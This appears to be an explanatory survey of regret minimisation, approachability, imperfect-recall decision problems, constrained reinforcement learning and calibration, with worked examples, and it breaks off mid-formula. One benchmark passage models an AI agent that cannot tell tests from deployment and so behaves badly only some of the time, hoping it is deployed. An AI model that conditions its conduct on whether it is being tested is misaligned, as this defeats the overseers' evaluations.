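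In a Markov game, two players act in each state, and both actions together determine the rewards and the next state. To either player, the other's changes of strategy look like changes in the rewards and transitions. Learning can then be hard because the player lacks information, not only because it lacks computing power. Suppose an episode has H steps, and the opponent gives a reward of 1 at the end only if the player has entered a secret sequence of H left or right moves. The best policy in hindsight enters the sequence every time, but the player gets no clue before finding it. With H = 30 there are about a billion sequences. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) similarly proves that, against an opponent whose fixed strategy may depend on the history, the regret after K episodes can be of the order of the smaller of K and 2^H, even if the game has a constant number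 of states and actions.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, found a similar obstacle when the player cannot see the opponent's actions. They therefore measured regret against a weaker benchmark, the value of the game, which is what a player can guarantee against the worst opponent. Their algorithm's regret is of order K^(2/3).

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to √K, again for a player who does not see the opponent's actions. It also uses a stronger benchmark, the value of the game if, in each state, the opponent could use only the mixed actions that they used in some episode. If the opponent never changes strategy, this benchmark equals the value of the best policy in hindsight.

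Liu and colleagues explain why earlier methods, with a separate learner in each state, could not reach this rate. Suppose a state in the second step of a game has a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. The running average of its loss rises only to 0.01. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the losses reported to the learner in the first step therefore total about 50, while the player's actual losses total 10,000. Forgetting old episodes faster shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. For one such method, they prove that regret can be of order K^(2/3) in a game with a single change of strategy.

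Their algorithm instead keeps a list of candidate tables, each of which predicts the future cost from every state. It lowers the weight of tables whose predictions are inconsistent from one step to the next, and combines the tables' policies separately in each state. This keeps the costs reported in each state close to the cost of the policy the player follows. The list is exponentially long, with up to 10⁷⁰ tables for ten states, ten steps and a million episodes. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

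### Approachability when the state moves

In 1993, Nahum Shimkin and Adam Shwartz extended approachability to Markov games, which game theorists also call stochastic games. Their approach requires a recurrence condition, meaning that play keeps returning to some fixed state, with return times that are not too long on average. The visits to this state divide play into cycles, and each cycle takes the place of one round in Blackwell's game.

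Let m be the average vector payoff after t steps, let s be the nearest point of the target set, and let G and L be the total payoff and the length of the next cycle. The player needs a policy for the cycle that satisfies

E[⟨m − s, G − L·s⟩] ≤ 0

against every opponent. Blackwell's expansion of the squared distance then works as before, with G − L·s as the new step. Its expected squared length is bounded if the cycle's length has a bounded mean square. The average payoff thus approaches the target at the usual 1/√T rate.

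In a stochastic game, a forcing policy replaces the forcing action. Approachability determines the direction in which to push the average payoff, and the player finds a policy that pushes that way by solving a stochastic game with scalar payoffs. If the model is known, dynamic programming can solve this game. Without the recurrence condition, the player may not get a second cycle in which to correct a bad first cycle.

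The no-regret target is not approachable in general. In 2003 Mannor and Shimkin defined a target based on what the player's best response would earn against stationary strategies that fit the opponent's observed behaviour. The player may be unable to attain this target, but can attain a relaxed target, its lower convex hull, if the recurrence condition holds. The relaxed target is never below the value of the game. Yu and colleagues note that when only the opponent's actions change the state, a no-regret algorithm in each state is enough.

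Approachability can also work without a model. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies games that are symmetric in every state, so that swapping the two players' actions reverses the sign of the payoff. The player sees the opponent's actions but never the payoffs. In each state, the player tries to make the pair of actions (a, b) occur as often as (b, a), because the payoffs of the two pairs cancel. Equal frequencies for all such pairs are an approachable target because a player who knew the opponent's mixed action could make them equal in expectation by playing the same one.

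This local rule works even when transitions change because the total payoff in each state stays close to zero no matter how often play visits it. Over T episodes of H steps with n actions and S states, the expected total payoff is within order n·√(TSH) of zero, the value of the game. This bound does not compare the player with the best policy in hindsight, which could have earned more against a weak opponent.

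### A game that Q-values do not solve

In 2006, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman constructed Markov games that have no stationary deterministic equilibrium. The version that Kash and colleagues tested has two states, and in each state only one player has a choice, to "keep" or to "send". If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and player 1 prefers to send again.

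The only stationary equilibrium is random, and player 1 sends with probability ⅔. A player who randomises in equilibrium has the same Q-value for both actions, so these values do not determine the correct probability, which is the one that makes the other player indifferent. Changing the rewards within a certain range changes the equilibrium probabilities but leaves all Q-values the same. Methods that choose actions from Q-values alone therefore cannot find this equilibrium, and the earlier solution method finds a cycle of strategies instead.

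Kash and colleagues ran local no-regret learning with six rules, giving each player access to the other's current policy. The average Q-values converged to their equilibrium values under all six. The average policies also settled, but only two rules reached ⅔:

- RM++, which accumulates only positive regrets
- optimistic multiplicative weights, a form of exponential weights that counts the latest payoff vector more than once

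The latest policy also converged under these two rules, but it kept cycling under regret matching, RM+, discounted regret matching and ordinary exponential weights. Both rules also converged in 100 runs each in which the program updated only the states it visited. Optimistic multiplicative weights needed more optimism than its theory for simpler games prescribes. It converged when it counted the latest vector four or more times, but not when it did so only twice.

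No proof covers these results. The convergence theorem for local no-regret learning assumes fixed transitions, but here each player's transitions change as the other learns. RM++ also lacks a valid no-regret guarantee. The evidence that it finds random equilibria of this kind comes from a single game with one set of rewards. In a small zero-sum football game, all six rules led to evenly matched players, so that test did not distinguish between them.

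## Decision problems with forgetting

In a Markov decision process, a player can forget everything except the current state and still play optimally. In most other problems, forgetting lowers the payoff a player can achieve, and methods that rely on full memory stop working.

A player has imperfect recall if some information set contains two positions that the player reached through different observations or actions of their own. For example, a player might pick a row of a table, forget which one, and then have to pick a column. Absentmindedness is an extreme form in which one path passes through the same information set twice, so the player cannot tell whether they have already faced the decision. The "player" can also be a team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of AI systems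 that must delete private data or that cannot distinguish a safety test from real use.

### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver leaves a bar at night and has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with payoff 0. A driver who passes both exits spends the night in a motel, with payoff 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver will not remember having passed one. A plan is therefore a single probability p of continuing at any intersection.

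The driver ends up at the motel with probability p² and at home with probability p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero and the payoff is 4/3. Always continuing earns 1, always exiting earns 0, and tossing a coin earns 1.25.

Randomising helps here although there is no opponent, because p appears squared in the payoff. If no path visits an information set twice, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at each set when the others stay fixed. The player can then replace the distribution at each set with a best action, one set at a time, without lowering the payoff, so randomising can be strictly better only when there is absentmindedness.

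### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction would start at the second intersection, where exiting yields 4 and continuing yields 1. The resulting plan is to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. The driver can't carry out this plan because it requires different actions at intersections that look the same.

The driver can only ask what each action is worth at "an intersection". A driver with plan p always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p, so the current one is the first with probability 1/(1 + p). If the driver follows p at any other intersection, the two actions are worth

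exit now: 4p/(1 + p), continue now: (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

If the driver always continues, exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1; if the driver always exits, exiting is worth 0 and continuing 4. The better action depends on p, the probability of continuing that the driver has chosen for this same decision, so there is no later decision to solve first. The two actions have equal value only at p = ⅔, where both are worth 8/5.

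This comparison changes only the current action. Piccione and Rubinstein also let the driver reconsider the plan for the rest of the trip on reaching an intersection. With p = ⅔, the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and would now prefer to continue with probability ⅓. The driver would keep the original plan only if p = 4/9, which earns 32/27 ≈ 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call the change of plan a paradox, since the driver knew in advance that they would reach an intersection and learns nothing new on arrival.

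Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart (who also developed regret matching) and Motty Perry deny that there is an inconsistency in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They argue that a driver decides only what to do at the current intersection and must take the behaviour at the other one as given, which makes ⅔ a consistent plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that most commentators reached the same plan from different assumptions. Piccione and Rubinstein see no compelling reason to rule out a driver who can revise the whole plan.

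### Maximising a polynomial

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, as is the player's expected payoff in any one-player decision tree. The probability of an outcome is the product of the action probabilities along its path, and a variable can appear more than once in this product if the player is absentminded. The best strategy therefore maximises this polynomial over a product of simplices, one for each information set.

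Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a polynomial can also be turned into a decision problem. For example, 2x²y − 3xyz becomes a problem in which chance first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks 2x²y, the player earns 4 for choosing "left" twice at the information set for x and once at the set for y. If it picks the other term, the player earns −6 for choosing "left" once each at the sets for x, y and z. All other paths give 0. The payoffs are double the coefficients because each term comes up only half the time.

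Finding the best strategy is NP-hard, even without absentmindedness. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Chance picks a clause, and the player is asked for the truth values of its three variables one at a time, without knowing the clause or remembering earlier answers. The payoff is 1 if the answers satisfy the clause. The player can guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when a single assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. With perfect recall, finding the best strategy in a one-player tree takes polynomial time.

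A more modest goal is a first-order optimum, a strategy from which no small shift of probability raises the payoff at a positive initial rate. Let ∂U(a) be the partial derivative of the payoff with respect to the probability of action a at information set I. It equals

∂U(a) = Σ_{h in I} P(reach h) · (expected payoff after taking a at h and following the strategy from then on).

For the driver, this gives 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting, which are the two values computed at the intersection, without their common denominator. A strategy is a first-order optimum if, at every information set, each action it uses has the largest derivative. The player then cannot gain by deviating on a single visit. Tewolde and colleagues call such strategies equilibria of causal decision theory, because under this theory only the effects of the current choice count, and these do not include the player's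 choices on other visits.

A first-order optimum can be poor. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the player earns 5 by choosing L on the first visit to an information set and R on the second, and any other path gives 0. A player who always chooses a third action, C, earns 0, but the derivatives with respect to the probabilities of L and R are both zero because deviating on only one visit never earns the 5. Choosing L and R with probability ½ each earns 5/4 on average.

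First-order optima are easier to compute. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and projects back onto the simplex after each, finds an approximate first-order optimum in a number of steps polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

### Regret matching on the gradient

Tewolde et al. (2026) apply regret matching to this problem. Each information set has its own regret matcher, whose payoff vector in each round contains the derivatives at the current strategy. As in counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), one pass down the tree and one pass up are enough to compute them.

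CFR itself does not carry over in general, because it leaves the player's own probability of reaching an information set out of the payoffs, and this relies on perfect recall. A player who forgets may have reached the information set in several ways, or may be visiting it for the second time. CFR still works for some mild forms of forgetting, which designers of poker programs introduce to shrink the game. The derivatives are defined for any form of forgetting, but they include the player's own reach probability. If a strategy never reaches an information set, all derivatives there are zero and the regret matcher's regrets do not change.

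For the driver there is one information set and the payoff vector is (4 − 2p, 4p). RM+ proceeds as follows from an even split:

| Round | p | Payoff vector (continue, exit) | Regrets of the round | Record Q afterwards | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (3, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 4) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | (3.6, 0.8) | (2.24, −0.56) | (2.74, 1.44) | 0.68 |
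| 4 | 0.656 | (2.689, 2.622) | (0.023, −0.044) | (2.763, 1.396) | 1.3330 |
| 5 | 0.664 | (2.671, 2.657) | (0.005, −0.009) | (2.768, 1.387) | 1.3333 |

The payoff falls for two rounds because the entries of Q are still small and each new regret changes the distribution a lot. By round 4 their sum S is about 4.16, and the steps are much smaller. Near the optimum, each round multiplies the distance from ⅔ by about 1 − 10/(3S), which is about a fifth for this S. If S were below 5/3, the driver would overshoot by more each time and move away from the optimum.

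The regret guarantee does not explain this convergence. When the payoff is not concave, a sequence of strategies can have no regret without coming near a first-order optimum. In a one-variable example from Anagnostides and colleagues, the strategy cycles through 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, where the slopes are 2, −1, −2 and 1. The slopes add up to zero, and so do the products of slope and position, so no fixed point would have done better against these slopes, even though each slope is at least 1 in absolute value.

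### The benchmark

Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, with between 86 and about 23 million positions, from three families.

In the simulation problems, a tester may test an AI agent several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell tests from deployment. Suppose the tester runs a test with probability 4/5, up to two times, and otherwise deploys the agent. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with payoff 0. In deployment, the agent earns 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

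(10 − 9g)·(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The maximum payoff is about 2.43, at g ≈ 0.55, so the possibility of a test makes a badly motivated agent behave well more than half the time. Always behaving badly (g = 0) earns 2 and is also a first-order optimum, because raising g slightly lowers the payoff.

In the detection problems, a player searches a network for members of hidden groups and remembers only the successful guesses, as in a game of Battleship without a record of misses. This models a system that must delete data about unsuitable candidates. The third family consists of random trees.

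The comparison included projected gradient descent, the adaptive gradient method AMSGrad, several versions of regret matching, and Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the global optimum. Each first-order method started from 12 random strategies, and the results are medians. Runs stopped when the first-order gap, the largest gain from changing strategy under a linear approximation, reached 10⁻⁶, or after 6,000 iterations or four hours (12 hours for three large problems). For each problem, Tewolde and colleagues reported gradient descent with the best of four learning rates and AMSGrad with the best of 27 settings, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

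| Method | Found the best value of any method | Reached a first-order optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| RM | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Predictive RM+ | 70.5% | 80.3% |

RM+ clearly beat gradient descent, but the comparison with AMSGrad is mixed. On the simulation problems, the first-order methods reached the same value, and RM+ was usually faster. With 4 million positions, it needed 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient descent 45. On a detection problem with 2.2 million positions, RM+ found a value of 16.36 after more than three hours, while AMSGrad settled at 15.87 after 23 minutes. On more than half of the random trees, AMSGrad found a higher value than RM+, for example 0.97 against 0.93 with 2 million positions. The tuning selected settings that converged quickly, which may have lowered AMSGrad's values. In practice,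 a user would also have to run the search over 27 settings.

Gurobi finished only on small problems, with up to about 100,000 positions in the simulation family and 20,000 in the others. Where it did finish, the first-order methods often reached the same value, but nothing guarantees this. Tewolde and colleagues construct two-action problems on which regret matching fails and gradient descent succeeds, or the reverse. In one, the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which has its maximum of 1 at x = ½. Regret matching that starts at any other interior point jumps to 0 or 1 in the second round, as the driver did, because only one of two actions can have positive regret after the first. The payoff and slope are both 0 there, so it stays at the worst possible point. Gradient descent that starts near ½ converges to the maximum. In another example, gradient descent gets stuck at a low peak in the middle, while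 regret matching jumps past it to the best point, at the edge.

### Why RM+ converges

When the benchmark first appeared, there was no proof that any of these regret-matching rules converges to a first-order optimum. Anagnostides and colleagues then proved it for RM+. Suppose there is one information set with n actions, and the derivatives within a round differ by at most 1. Let the gap be the largest derivative minus the average under the current distribution. The argument has three parts:

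- Against a fixed payoff vector, one update of RM+ raises the player's earnings by at least gap²/S, as in planning with true Q-values. S is the sum of the entries of the new Q.
- The payoff vector changes as the strategy moves, so this gain can vanish when the steps are large. Once Q is long enough, the steps are so small that at least half of the gain remains. The required length depends on n and on how quickly the gradient changes.
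- Q cannot stay short while the gap is large, because every round adds at least gap² to its squared length. In the driver's second round the gap was 2, and the squared length rose from 0.25 to 4.25.

After t rounds, S is at most n√t, by the same bound that makes RM+ no-regret. Once Q is long enough, the payoff therefore rises by at least ε²/(2n√t) per round as long as the gap exceeds ε. Over T such rounds, the total rise is at least ε²√T/(2n), which cannot exceed the range of the payoff function. Hence RM+ reaches a gap of ε in O(1/ε⁴) rounds.

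With several information sets, the same rate holds if each Q starts at a suitable positive value. If every Q starts at zero, as is usual, the guarantee weakens to order 1/ε⁸.

### Why plain regret matching can stall

Regret matching has no such guarantee because an action's accumulated negative regret can delay the player's switch to it, as in the earlier example where the best action changes halfway.

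Anagnostides and colleagues turn this delay into an exponential one. Their games have two players with identical payoffs, which is the same problem as one player who picks a row, forgets it and picks a column. The central part of the smallest interesting version is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
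| Row 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The player can raise the payoff from 1 to 7 by changing the row, then the column, then the row again, and so on. Moving from 5 to 6 requires switching to row 3. While the player is earning 1 to 4, they use only columns 1 and 4, where row 3 pays nothing, so its regret falls each round by whatever the player earns. When the player reaches 5, row 3 pays one more than row 2, and its regret starts to rise by 1 per round. The player therefore has to wait about as many rounds as the total payoff earned by then before switching to row 3.

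In larger tables the player waits like this at every step, and each wait further lowers the regret of later actions. The wait at payoff k is at least (k − 2)/2 times as long as the one before. For a table with 10 rows and columns, plus one extra row and column where play starts, the bound is more than 600 million rounds before the player first reaches the top payoff. Regret matching remains no-regret throughout this time, because the better row would have earned less over all the past rounds.

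The benchmark showed no such collapse, and RM found the best value as often as RM+. The worst case requires a long chain of improvements in which each action looks bad until the previous step is complete.

RM+ also slows down as Q grows, because its steps shrink. Anagnostides and colleagues show that multiplying Q by a constant factor slightly below 1 after every round reduces the bound to order 1/ε² for problems without absentmindedness, if the information sets update in turn. With absentmindedness, this discounting can do harm. Near the driver's optimum the new regrets are almost zero, so Q would keep shrinking until its entries added up to less than 5/3, and the next steps would push the driver away from ⅔ again.

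## Target sets for constraints, calibration and swap regret

In most of the problems so far, the vector payoff recorded regret against fixed actions. Blackwell's approachability theorem holds for any bilinear vector payoff and any closed convex target, so a player can also use it to satisfy constraints, to rule out finer kinds of regret such as swap regret, or to make forecasts that match observed frequencies.

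### Constraints in a Markov decision process

In a constrained MDP, each step yields a vector of measurements, such as a reward and a cost. The player wants the expected discounted totals to lie in a convex target set.

In the earlier two-state example, with discount factor ½, the player can "stay" in A for a reward of 1 per step or "go" to B for a reward of 3 in every later step. If each step in B also costs 1, always staying has a total reward of 2 and no cost, while going immediately has a total reward of 3 and a total cost of 1. If the player wants a reward of at least 2.3 and a cost of at most 0.4, neither policy meets both requirements.

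Subtracting a penalty w for each unit of cost doesn't solve the problem. Staying is then worth 2 and going is worth 3 − w, so the policy from dynamic programming is to always go if w is below 1 and always stay if w is above 1. A player who tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode, and goes with probability 0.4, has an average reward of 2.4 and an average cost of 0.4.

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use approachability to find such mixtures. Let z list how far each total is on the wrong side of its limit, which is (0.3, −0.4) for staying and (−0.7, 0.6) for going. The target is the region where no coordinate is positive, as in the regret game. The algorithm keeps a steering direction λ with one non-negative weight per coordinate. In each round it does the following:

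1. Turn the measurements into a single reward, −⟨λ, z⟩. In the example this is λ₁·reward − λ₂·cost, plus a constant.
2. Solve the MDP for this reward, by dynamic programming or with a learning algorithm.
3. Add η·z for the resulting policy to λ and reset negative entries to zero. If λ is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.

With η = ½ and λ starting at zero, the first rounds are:

| Round | λ | Value of "stay" | Value of "go" | Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
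|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | go | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | 0 | −0.3 | stay | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.35 | go | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | (0, 0.4) | 0 | −0.4 | stay | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (0.15, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.25 | stay | 2.4 | 0.4 |

In round 3, staying yields 0.15 per step, or 0.3 in total. Each step in B yields 3 × 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.35, so B is worth 0.7 and going is worth half of that, 0.35. Dynamic programming therefore chooses "go". Adding ½·(−0.7, 0.6) to λ gives (−0.2, 0.4), and the reset makes it (0, 0.4). After five rounds, the player has two policies that go and three that stay, and drawing one of the five at random for each episode meets both limits.

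λ follows the RM+ update, with constraint violations in place of regrets and a bound on its length. Solving the MDP with reward −⟨λ, z⟩ gives the forcing action, because if any mixture of policies meets the constraints, the best policy for this reward has a value of at least zero.

The guarantee applies to averages over episodes. In the example, 40% of episodes have a cost of 1, above the limit of 0.4, so this method doesn't suit a cost that must stay within the limit in every episode.

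If every measurement vector has length at most B and the solver is exact, the distance from the target after T rounds exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most B/((1−γ)√T). Errors in solving the MDP and estimating z add to this bound and do not shrink as T grows. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the player would have to solve a million MDPs to guarantee a distance within 0.1 of the smallest possible. Miryoosefi and colleagues reduce the work by accepting any policy whose value is close to zero or higher, and by checking whether an earlier policy qualifies.

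If the target is not a cone, the method adds a constant coordinate κ to the measurements. When κ is the length of the target's longest vector divided by √(2δ), this can understate distances by a factor of up to 1 + δ. If the longest vector has length 1 and δ = 0.02, κ is 5, which makes the bound six times as large when B = 1.

They tested the method on a small grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The discounted crash probability had to be at most 0.2 and the reward at least −0.17. The method met both limits after about 8,000 steps, about as quickly as an earlier method, RCPO. They had set the reward limit just below RCPO's final reward, so the test shows only that their method can match RCPO. Their method could also keep the rover's visits within a fixed distance of an even spread over part of the grid, a constraint RCPO cannot handle.

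### Unknown environments and opponents

Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, had already used steering directions in a harder setting, where the player doesn't know the model, an opponent may influence rewards and transitions, and the goal concerns long-run averages. They illustrate the idea with a heater that always makes a room too warm and a cooler that always makes it too cold. Neither keeps the temperature in the desired range, but the player can keep the average there by cooling when the average is too high and heating when it is too low.

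With several measurements there are infinitely many directions, and a learning algorithm needs time to find a good policy for each one. Mannor and Shimkin therefore use a finite grid of directions, with a separate learning algorithm for each. In each cycle between returns to a fixed state, the player follows the algorithm whose grid direction is closest to the direction from the current average to the target. To come within ε of the target, the grid needs at most a constant times (2M/ε)^k directions, where k is the number of measurements and M is the largest length of a reward vector. For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 400 times the constant for two measurements and 3.2 million times the constant for five. Mannor and Shimkin also give an algorithm that works on one direction at a time, keeping each direction long enough to learn a good policy for it.

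To maximise reward under a cost limit c, the learner must also find out how much reward is attainable. For any penalty w, let v(w) be the maximum of reward minus w times cost. No policy that respects the limit can earn more than v(w) + w·c. In the two-state example with c = 0.4, this bound is 2.7 for w = ½, 2.4 for w = 1 and 2.8 for w = 2. The smallest bound, 2.4, is the best attainable reward. The learner estimates v(w) for its grid of directions and steers toward the resulting target.

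If the model is known and there is no opponent, approachability is unnecessary because linear programming solves a constrained MDP directly. A single stationary policy is enough if it may randomise. In the example, going with probability ¼ at every step in A also gives a reward of 2.4 and a cost of 0.4. Against an opponent, stationary policies can fail on targets that a policy with memory can approach. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) extends the approach to continuous states and actions with a single learner that trains a policy and value estimates together.

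Sometimes the rewards and costs have no known structure, and the player doesn't know which limits are feasible. Mannor and colleagues prove that the player then cannot, in general, reach the smallest enlargement of the target that a fixed mixed action would have reached in hindsight. The analogous goal for scalar payoffs, having no regret, is achievable.

### Swap regret

Swap regret measures what the player would have gained by replacing each action, every time they took it, with the best substitute for it. Suppose the payoff vectors alternate between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the player takes the first action in odd rounds and the third in even rounds. The player earns ½ per round on average. Always taking the second or third action would earn the same, so the regret against the best fixed action is zero. But replacing the first action with the second would have earned 1 in every round.

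The vector payoff now has an entry for every ordered pair of actions,

x(i)·(ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)),

and the target is again the region with no positive entry. A player who knew ℓ could take the best action, so the response condition holds. To find the forcing action, let W(i, j) be the positive part of the accumulated regret for not replacing i with j. The inner product of W with the next payoff is

Σⱼ ℓ(j) · [ Σᵢ W(i, j)·x(i) − x(j)·Σₖ W(j, k) ].

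This is zero for every ℓ if each bracket is zero. For that, x must be a distribution that stays unchanged when probability flows from i to j at rate W(i, j). For example, if W(1, 2) = 2, W(2, 3) = W(3, 1) = 1 and the rest are zero, then x = (⅕, ⅖, ⅖), and ⅖ flows into and out of each action. The player solves a system of n linear equations in each round, instead of doing the single division in regret matching.

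Despite the larger number of entries, the squared length of a round's vector is at most (n − 1)L² for payoffs in an interval of length L, because the weights x(i) add up to 1. The regret for any one pair is therefore at most L√((n−1)T), about the same as the bound for ordinary regret. Swap regret adds up the regret for the best replacement of each of the n actions, which raises the bound to about L·n·√T. Blum and Mansour obtained a bound of order √(Tn ln n) by another method.

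### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a list of actions, one per player, from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by taking a different action. A traffic light is an example, since a driver who sees green expects the others to see red.

Suppose the mediator draws a past round at random and tells each player what they did in it. A player's expected gain from playing j whenever told i is their average regret for that pair. If these regrets go to zero for all players, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs, unlike the convergence to Nash equilibrium in self-play.

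In Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, the player repeats the last action or switches to another in proportion to W. This reaches the same result without solving the linear system, because the player's switches between actions follow the flow.

### Swap regret on general convex sets

In decision trees and many other problems, the player picks a point p from a convex set in d dimensions, and there is no short list of actions to compare in pairs. Linear swap regret measures how much better the player could have done by changing every past choice with the same affine map from the set to itself. On the simplex, this is ordinary swap regret.

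Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, treat swap regret minimization as an approachability problem. The vector payoff contains every product ℓ(i)·p(j) and every ℓ(i), where ℓ is now a vector of losses, for a total of d² + d numbers. The target is the smallest convex set that contains the payoffs of a player who always responds optimally to ℓ. Projecting onto this set would be difficult, so they use Bernstein and Shimkin's response-based strategy, which here requires solving one zero-sum game and computing one best response per round.

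The linear swap regret of this algorithm is of order d√T. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of order d⁴√T and ran the slow ellipsoid method in every round. For d = 10, the new bound guarantees a given average regret in a millionth as many rounds, up to constant factors.

The bound requires first stretching the set so that it is not much longer in some directions than in others. To do this, the player needs the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set combined with its mirror image. Efficient methods can compute this ellipsoid if the set is a polytope with an explicit description, but not if the player can only query the set for best responses.

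Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d√T on every set once T is at least of order d⁴. In their construction, the opponent makes many strategies profitable in turn. A player who follows these changes makes widely varying choices, which strengthens the benchmark because a single map can assign a different replacement to each choice.

### Calibrated forecasts

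On days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. No deterministic forecasting rule guarantees calibration against an opponent who knows the rule. The opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so any given forecast is always off in the same direction, by at least 50 percentage points.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) shows that a forecaster can achieve calibration by randomising slightly. The forecaster switches only between two neighbouring values, which hides just the last digit of the forecast.

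Abernethy and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. The forecaster chooses a distribution w over the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Entry i of the vector payoff is w(i)·(y − i/m), so its average is positive if it rained more often than forecast on days with forecast i/m, and negative if it rained less often. The target is the set of vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1/(2m). A forecaster who knew the probability of rain could announce the nearest value on the grid, which is off by at most 1/(2m), so the response condition holds.

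The forcing action is also simple. Let θ be the steering direction, with entries between −1 and 1. If it is positive at one value and negative at the next, the forecaster randomises between the two so that the weighted entries cancel. Suppose m = 10, and θ is 0.6 at 30% and −0.2 at 40%. The forecaster says 30% with probability ¼ and 40% with probability ¾. The inner product of θ with the payoff is then

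0.15·(y − 0.3) − 0.15·(y − 0.4) = 0.015,

whether or not it rains. This is below the 0.05 that the target allows.

Finding the two neighbours takes a binary search, and the payoff has at most two nonzero entries, so the work per round grows only with ln m. The error beyond 1/(2m) is of order √(m/T), so a grid ten times as fine needs ten times as many rounds to keep this error the same. For a fixed grid, *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) proves that the 1/√T rate is optimal in this game.

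The grid grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, prove that calibration is possible for any finite number A of outcomes. Their vector has A entries for each forecast on the grid, and a grid with spacing ε has about (1/ε)^(A−1) forecasts. For three outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 forecasts and 30,000 entries. The Euclidean distance shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the size of the vector, because each round changes only the entries of one forecast. But the calibration error adds up absolute values over all entries, so its bound does depend on the size of the vector.

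For this error measure, the projection takes time roughly proportional to the number of entries. Most of the computation goes into finding the forcing action, and the total work per round is of order (1/ε)^(A+1). To remove the leftover error of ε, the forecaster has to refine the grid over time, and the error then shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/(A+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with two outcomes and 10,000 times as many with three.

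Calibration also leads to correlated equilibrium. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) let two players each make calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and play a best response to the forecast. On the rounds with a given forecast, the other player's actions occur with about the forecast frequencies, so no other action would have earned noticeably more on those rounds than the one chosen.

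### Prediction intervals

Conformal prediction turns a forecast of a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, into an interval. With 99 saved forecast errors and a target of 90% coverage, the interval extends above and below the forecast by the 90th smallest error. The coverage guarantee holds if the order of the data carries no information, which is often false for data that arrive over time.

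Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the miss rate αₜ used to build the interval after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η·(0.1 − missₜ),

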